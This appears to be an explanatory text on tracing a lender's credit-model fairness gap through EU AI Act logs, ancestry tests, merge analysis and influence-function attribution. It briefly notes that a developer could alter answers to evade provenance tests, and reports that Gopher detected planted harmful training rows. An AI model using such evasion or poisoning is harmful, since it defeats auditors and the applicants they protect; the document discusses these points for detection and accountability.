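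A regulator could decide that the six-month minimum is too short for such a system, since the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The lender would be unwise to rely on the minimum, because an organisation that did so could delete the evidence before anyone knew it mattered.

Even a complete log kept for a long time only records what happened. To test possible causes of a gap, the lender also has to keep working copies of its old models and their training data, which Article 12 does not require.

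### Privacy, storage and secrecy

The most serious objection to detailed logs is that they create a new collection of personal information. A thief or a marketing department might want to misuse an entry that lists a person's income, district, score and later default. Singh and colleagues accept that provenance records may be sensitive and bring their own legal obligations. Separate tables, restricted access and fixed deletion dates reduce the danger but don't remove it. A lender should probably not keep the full entry forever, even if a future investigator might want it.

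Hashing the input gives little protection if a field has only a few thousand possible values, such as a postcode, because anyone can hash all of them and look for a match. Hashing with a secret key prevents this as long as nobody steals the key.

Deletion can also remove evidence of an influence that continues. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants gave the example of a line fitted through a set of points. Removing one person's point from the file does not move the line. Similarly, an applicant may have a right to have a record erased, but a model trained on that record stays the same unless the lender retrains it. After the erasure, the log would no longer account for everything that shaped the model.

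Storage cost is a weak objection to logging decisions in a system like the lender's. At 10 kilobytes per entry, 1,000 decisions a day take up less than 4 gigabytes a year. A copy of a base model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, adds 16 gigabytes. A hospital with 1,000 scans a day at 50 megabytes each would need 18 terabytes a year, but it usually keeps the scans anyway, so the log can point to them. Storage cost becomes a problem with observed provenance, where a platform records every movement of data whether or not it affected a decision.

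Vendors have a stronger case when they object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. A list of training documents could help a competitor, and repeated access to a model could help someone copy it. However, the lender may not need the list, because it could give the vendor a set of invented loan applications and ask for the results from earlier versions of the base model. Those results would help show when a bias appeared, and the vendor would not have to reveal the documents.

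From December 2027, Article 25(4) will require the lender and the supplier of its base model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the lender needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment introduced fines for breaching this rule. It also kept general-purpose AI models outside the exemption for free and open-source components. But the agreement has to cover only what compliance requires, and the supplier could reasonably dispute whether that includes the history of its training data.

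Article 25(2) has a larger gap. When a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the lender without the evidence it most needs.

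### When one organisation explains and another holds the evidence

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to have the deployer explain certain decisions based on high-risk systems. If the lender scores applicants through a vendor's online service, the lender must give the explanation, but the vendor may hold the log. Deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. The vendor must also keep its logs if it is the provider, but it can delete them after six months if that period is appropriate. The lender might receive a complaint in the eighth month and find that neither company has the log entry.

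The lender can prevent this with a contract that gives it a copy of each entry at the time of the decision. Singh and colleagues suggest such contracts. They also describe an arrangement in which each organisation keeps its own records and answers queries from the others. That would expose less personal data, but it works only if every organisation keeps its records long enough and describes them compatibly.

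An organisation may also have a reason to keep a poor log, because a good one could prove it responsible for discrimination, although a good log could equally prove that it acted properly. To make tampering easier to detect, the lender can include in each entry a hash of the previous one and regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. If someone later alters an old entry, the hashes will no longer match, but this check does not reveal decisions that were never logged.

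Under Article 77, national bodies that enforce equality law can go through the authority that supervises AI systems to obtain documents created under the Act. The July amendment requires that authority to request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could therefore get access to the lender's log even if the lender did not volunteer it. But the Act does not require the log to include applicants' race.

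## Tests that trace a model or a disparity back to its source

An equality body with the lender's log could trace a decision to the loan model and then to the vendor's base model, where the record would probably end. *Ancestry tests* compare models with one another to try to trace the source further. *Attribution* estimates how much particular rows of training data contributed to a model's behaviour. Either method can suggest where a fairness gap came from, but to establish the cause, the lender has to replace the suspected source and see whether the gap changes.

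### Models with no recorded parent

Developers can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, without saying what they built it from. The site offers a *model card*, a written description, and a field for naming the base model, but both are optional and nobody verifies them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the models have no card, although another passage puts the share at over 50%.

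Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, quote the 60% as the share of models with no documented parent, but Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models name a parent, which puts that share above 70%. Some of these models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but that is expensive and probably explains few of the missing entries.

Information about training data is also getting scarcer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

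Horwitz and colleagues propose a *model atlas*, a graph that links each model to the ones it came from. If researchers found a bias in one model, anyone could look up the models derived from it. The lender could use such a graph to decide what to test, though a base model's bias does not always persist after fine-tuning.

### Comparing a model's answers with those of its suspected parent

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derived model should continue a text the way its parent does more often than an unrelated model would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turns this into a test that needs only the models' answers. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares how often the tested model agrees with its suspected parent and how often it agrees with *control models*, which do similar work but are not its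 ancestors.

1. The tester chooses random short prompts, avoiding ones such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue with "be".
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the suspected parent and the controls, and records the next token from each.
3. For the suspected parent and for each control, the tester calculates the share of prompts on which its token matches the suspect's.
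4. The tester reports a parent only if its share is significantly higher than every control's.

Suppose the vendor's model matches a public model on 45% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 38%. The difference is about 5.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the same percentages would differ by only one standard error.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections from Hugging Face, with over 600 models in all. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the test found.

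| Prompts | Precision, larger models (1–4 billion parameters) | Recall | Precision, smaller models | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Precision was lower than with fewer prompts because a larger set lets the test detect weaker similarities, some of which have nothing to do with descent. For example, two medical models trained on similar texts may agree unusually often even if their developers never shared any weights.

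The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and coding. A lender testing a model trained on financial documents would need other financial models as controls. Otherwise, it might conclude that two models share an ancestor when they only share a subject.

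The test also assumes that the developer did not try to hide the model's origin. A developer who knew how the test worked could alter the model's answers to make them less like the parent's.

### Comparing samples of the weights

If the vendor supplies the model's weights, the lender can compare those directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads 100–300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes. It selects weights by their position in the network, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It then measures how closely the samples match, along with three other kinds of similarity, and combines the results into a probability.

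Related models can score much higher on similarity than unrelated ones. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, where 1 is a perfect match, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose publishers had documented their origins. It picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test. It also produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small. A true false-positive rate of almost 3% could have produced it, even if the comparisons were fully independent.

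The tool can miss some kinds of descent. It found no match for SOLAR 10.7B, whose developers had added layers to an existing model, because it cannot line up networks of different depths. It also cannot detect distillation, since the student model doesn't reuse the teacher's weights. If both started from the same base model, the tool could link them to that base, but this would not show that the student had trained on the teacher's text.

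### Working out the recipe of a merged model

Developers often *merge* models by averaging their weights, so a model can have several parents. Most merging methods are roughly a weighted sum. Because modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, the sample from the merged model is roughly the same weighted sum of the parents' samples:

merged sample ≈ a₁ × (sample from parent 1) + a₂ × (sample from parent 2) + …

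Ordinary regression gives unstable estimates of the shares a₁, a₂ and so on, because the parents usually come from the same base model and are nearly identical. Bin Adil and Aamir require the shares to add up to one, which lets them subtract the base model from every sample. This leaves the changes that each parent's fine-tuning made, which usually differ enough to tell apart.

The method was checked on merges whose creators had published the recipe. For Monarch-7B, the published shares of the three parent models were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still classified the result as "ambiguous" because adding the other parents explained only 22% of what the best single parent left unexplained. The tool requires 30% to report a merge, since an ordinary fine-tuned model can reach about 25% by chance.

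The recovered recipe also depends on the list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the calculation assigned a share of 0.44 to one of its grandparents.

Even a correct recipe shows only how the weights were combined, not how the merged model behaves. If a biased model made up 36% of the vendor's merge, the merged model would not necessarily have 36% of that model's bias, because the other parents might cancel the bias or share it.

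### Which model came first

The answer-based test cannot show which of two models descends from the other. If model A's answers match model B's on 45% of prompts, B's match A's on the same 45%. The direction matters to an investigator because fine-tuning can pass a bias from a parent model to its child, but not the reverse.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, find the direction from the examples used in fine-tuning. Training on a task makes a model assign higher probabilities to that task's examples, and its children inherit most of this change. For each pair of models, Ogawa and colleagues measure how the average log-probability differs on every task, then calculate:

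score = largest increase − the larger of (second-largest increase, size of the largest decrease)

TRACE-Edge scores possible parent-child pairs of models and chooses the family tree with the highest total score. For example, a developer might train model A on maths problems, then train a copy of it on translation to make model B. From A to B, the figure for translation rises by 0.8, maths stays the same, and a third task falls by 0.1. Subtracting the largest decrease from the largest increase gives a score of 0.7. In the other direction, from B to A, the largest increase is 0.1 and the largest decrease is 0.8, so the score is −0.7. A grandparent usually gets a low score too, because two tasks have improved since then.

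Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. The table shows how often each method identified the right parent.

| Method | With the actual training examples | With similar examples not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| TRACE-Set, which first estimates the tasks each model trained on | 84% | 50% |
| Similarity of answers | 62% | 51% |
| Assuming that every model comes directly from the original | 32% | 32% |

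An outsider rarely has the training examples, so the right-hand column is more realistic. In that column, TRACE-Edge has only a small advantage over plain similarity. The experiments also gave every method the original model and included every model in the family, and they did not cover merged models.

Access to the weights also helps test whether one model descends from another. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract the child's weights from the suspected parent's and add the difference to the parent's starting weights, which produces a third model. If the child does descend from the parent, the behaviour of the child and the third model together should account for the parent's behaviour. They train a small network to recognise when this is the case.

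On models from the Llama 3.1 8B family, this method detected 97% of true relationships and misidentified 2% of false ones as true. On the Qwen2.5 1.5B family, the rates were 99% and 1%. The method could also distinguish parent models from grandparents. Among image classifiers, similarity scores clustered around 0.83–0.88 for parents and 0.54–0.57 for grandparents, and were mostly below 0.20 for unrelated models.

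### Why a false accusation usually costs more

A company that receives a positive result may sue another developer, or withdraw a working model and train a new one. Nikolić and colleagues point out that if the result is false, the company bears those costs for nothing. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool can make, so it reports descent only at a probability of 90% or more and labels anything between 50% and 90% inconclusive.

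In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between internal measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the typical range for unrelated models, 0.3 to 0.7.

A test with a low error rate can also produce mostly false positives when few of the models it screens are true descendants. Suppose a bank screens 1,000 models, 20 of which derive from a faulty one. A test that detects 90% of true descendants and wrongly flags 2% of other models would flag 18 models correctly and about 20 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged models would be false positives. Nikolić and colleagues measured precision on collections in which most models were derived, and it would be lower in a collection with few true descendants.

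Failing to detect a model's ancestor can also do harm, particularly to the applicants whom a biased model turns down. If the lender only wants to decide whether to run another fairness test, a false alarm wastes some staff time, so a lower threshold makes sense. It should use a much stricter threshold before it publicly accuses its vendor.

### Estimating the effect of removing training rows

Ancestry tests show nothing about the 200,000 officer decisions that the lender used for fine-tuning. To find out which of those matter, the lender could retrain the model without each possible group of applicants, but there are far too many groups. An *influence function* estimates what retraining would show. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, derive one that can estimate the change in a fairness gap when a developer removes a set of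 rows, S:

change in gap ≈ (1/n) × ∇F(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (sum of ∇L(z, θ) over the rows z in S)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of training rows |
| θ | The trained model's weights |
| F(θ) | The fairness gap, measured on separate test cases |
| ∇F(θ) | How much the gap changes as each weight increases |
| L(z, θ) | The model's error on training row z |
| ∇L(z, θ) | How much that error changes as each weight increases |
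| H | The curvature of the average training error, or how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H, which converts a pull on the weights into a distance |

At the end of training, the loss gradients from the individual rows cancel out. Removing some rows leaves gradients that no longer cancel, and retraining shifts the weights until they do. The weights shift further in directions where the loss has low curvature. Multiplying the shift by ∇F(θ), the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights, estimates the change in the gap.

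Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training rows, and the lender removes 50 of the rows. For each removed row, ∇L is −0.4, which means that the model's error on that row falls as the weight rises, so including these rows in training raised the weight. If the curvature is 0.2, removing them changes the weight by (1/1,000) × (50 × −0.4) ÷ 0.2 = −0.1. If the gap grows by 50 percentage points for each unit of weight, this change shrinks it by about 5 points.

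The formula requires a gap that changes smoothly, but a slight change in a weight may not move any applicant across the approval threshold. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) therefore measures the gap using the model's scores instead of yes-or-no decisions.

Yao and Liu also extend the method from removing rows to changing them. To estimate the effect of a different label, they replace ∇L(z, θ) with the difference between its values for the original row and the altered one. The lender could use this to estimate how the gap would change if the officers had approved certain applicants whom they declined. Changing an applicant's group is harder, because the applicant's income, job and address might have been different too. Yao and Liu train another network to generate a plausible version of the person, so the estimate depends partly on how realistic that version is.

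### How Gopher searches for groups of rows

A list of 10,000 influential row numbers would not help an investigator much. Pradhan and colleagues built a system called Gopher to look for groups that people can describe, such as "women aged 45 or over". It measures a group's responsibility for the gap as:

responsibility = (original gap − gap without the group) ÷ original gap

Gopher starts with single conditions, such as "aged 45 or over", and combines them, keeping a combination only if its estimated effect is larger than that of either part. In most of the experiments it ignored groups with less than 5% of the rows. It then ranks the remaining groups by responsibility divided by their share of the rows and leaves out any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked group.

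The simplest influence estimate adds up the effects of individual rows as if each were the only one removed, which works poorly for groups of similar rows. In the one-weight example, suppose the 50 rows account for a fifth of the total curvature. Removing them also removes a fifth of the resistance to change, so the weight moves by about 0.125 instead of 0.1, and the gap shrinks by about 6 points instead of 5. *Second-order* estimates include a correction for this effect. They were closer to the results of retraining when Pradhan and colleagues compared the methods on German credit records.

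Gopher uses estimates for its search, but Pradhan and colleagues retrained the models to measure the effects of removing the groups it found. On records of 1,000 German bank customers, the model favoured older people. Removing women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training rows, reduced the gap between older and younger people by 55%. Removing men of the same age who had paid back all their credit on time, another 6% of the rows, reduced it by 36%.

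The results were weaker for a neural network that predicted incomes from US records. The second-order estimates were much too low, even though the network had only one hidden layer of ten units. Removing the highest-ranked group, about 8% of the rows, reduced the gap by 12%. A simpler method based on first-order estimates found groups whose removal reduced the gap almost as much.

The income data also show a weakness in Gopher's ranking, which favors small groups and so can miss a fault that affects half the data. The records give household income for married people, which makes married men look like high earners. Removing everyone who was married would have eliminated nearly all of the gap, but Gopher did not rank this group near the top because it contained 47% of the rows.

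Gopher's estimates may be more useful for finding deliberate tampering. When Pradhan and colleagues added harmful rows to a training set, a standard detector of unusual data found none of them. They then grouped the training rows by similarity and ranked the groups by estimated influence, and the top two groups contained almost 70% of the harmful rows.

A group can have a large effect on the gap without containing any errors. The older German women may have been good customers whom the bank recorded correctly. An investigator can use Gopher to decide where to look, but needs outside evidence, such as the original files, to determine whether the labels are wrong.

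### Attribution for a language model

The same calculation is impractical for a large language model. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so developers can only approximate it. Errors appeared in a network of ten units, which is a reason to check any such approximation by retraining, but retraining a base model is very expensive. It also may not give a clear answer, as Yahia and colleagues found with small models.

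If the lender freezes the base model and trains only the last layer on its past decisions, it could estimate which of those decisions widened the gap. Influence estimates work well for simple models, and the last layer is close to one. The estimates would not show which of the vendor's documents widened the gap.

### Recognising a source without knowing its effect

Knowing where data came from may not help a developer decide which data to use. Armstrong (2026) studied this in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, using model-written text about financial risk. A classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage with 98.7% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0% after a model rewrote them in the style of company filings. A lender that bought synthetic applications without a record of their origin might therefore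 be unable to determine their origin from the text.

Armstrong then tested whether information about the source helped in choosing training data. In each of three successive rounds, a small language model generated 160 passages and was retrained on 80 of them, chosen by one of several rules. One rule kept the passages that the source classifier labeled with the least confidence. Another kept those that were most predictable to a separate reference model. Armstrong measured the damage by how much worse the retrained model became at predicting human-written text.

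The damage grew by 7.37 points per round under the source rule and 7.54 under the predictability rule, with five runs of each. It grew by 7.39 when passages were chosen at random. The difference between the two main rules was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.746), even though they selected mostly different passages.

The experiment was too small to show that the rules are equally good, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more per round. It also measured prediction quality, not bias. The same model had written all 160 passages in each round, so the source rule selected passages by how typical they looked rather than by which model wrote them. The result still shows that a very accurate source detector can be of no apparent help in deciding which passages to keep.

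### Replacing one part at a time

To find out what causes its 14-point approval gap, the lender has to build versions of its model that differ only in the suspected part. If it suspects the base model, it can fine-tune a different one on the same data. If it suspects the officers' decisions, it can ask a review panel to decide the old applications again and train on the new decisions. If it suspects the join that dropped 1,600 applicants with no credit file, it can keep those applicants. It then runs every version on the same test applications with the same approval threshold.

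With three parts and two versions of each, there are eight combinations. The results might look like this:

| Officers' decisions | Join | Gap with the vendor's base model | Gap with another base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 14 points | 12 points |
| Original | Repaired | 13 points | 11 points |
| Reviewed | Original | 11 points | 4 points |
| Reviewed | Repaired | 10 points | 3 points |

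Changing only the base model reduces the gap by 2 points, and changing only the decisions reduces it by 3. Changing both reduces it by 10, because the model had learned from each to penalise the same district, and either was enough to preserve most of the effect. A lender that tested only one change at a time might therefore conclude that neither source was very important. Repairing the join removes 1 point regardless of the other changes. Three points remain after all the changes, so the lender has either missed a cause or found a difference that reflects the applicants' circumstances.

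Training involves some randomness, so the lender should build each version several times. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs of each version would make the 10-point effect obvious. The join's 1-point effect would be harder to see. If the lender compared all 20 runs with the original join to all 20 with the repaired one, the difference would have a standard error of about half a point, making the effect just large enough to distinguish from chance.

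Each replacement can also change something other than the suspected bias. A different base model may be larger or better at reading applications. An earlier version from the same vendor might be a closer match, but it might have the same bias. An ancestry test is useful here because a replacement that shares a parent with the original could have inherited the same bias. The gap could then remain after the swap, and investigators could wrongly rule out the base model as its source.

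The officers' decisions are difficult to replace because the model needs labels. A panel that relabels the applications should not see the original decisions, and its members may have prejudices of their own. If the lender used repayment as the label instead, it would have no labels for declined applicants. If it removed one branch's decisions, it should also remove the same number of randomly chosen decisions in a separate run, to check whether the smaller training file explains the change.

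The best repair for the join is to find the missing credit files, so the lender does not have to fill the blanks with made-up values.

| Comparison | What the lender must have kept |
|---|---|
| Different base model | The exact version of the original base model, the fine-tuning file, the code and the settings |
| Reviewed decisions | The applications as the officers saw them, the original decisions, and the lending policy at the time |
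| Repaired join | Both files from before the join, an identifier for each applicant, and the code for the join and for filling in blanks |
| All three | The test applications with each applicant's group, the approval threshold and the other rules |

The lender should begin by rebuilding its current model without changing anything. If the rebuilt model has a gap of 9 points on the test applications and the deployed model has a gap of 14, something is missing from the records, such as a setting or a later version of a file. The lender would have to find it before the other comparisons could explain the deployed model's gap.

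If the vendor offers the base model only as an online service and has withdrawn the old version, the lender cannot rebuild the original. It could still test the reviewed decisions and the repaired join with a different base model. In the example, the lender would find that the decisions account for 8 points with that model, but it could not discover that they account for only 3 with the vendor's.
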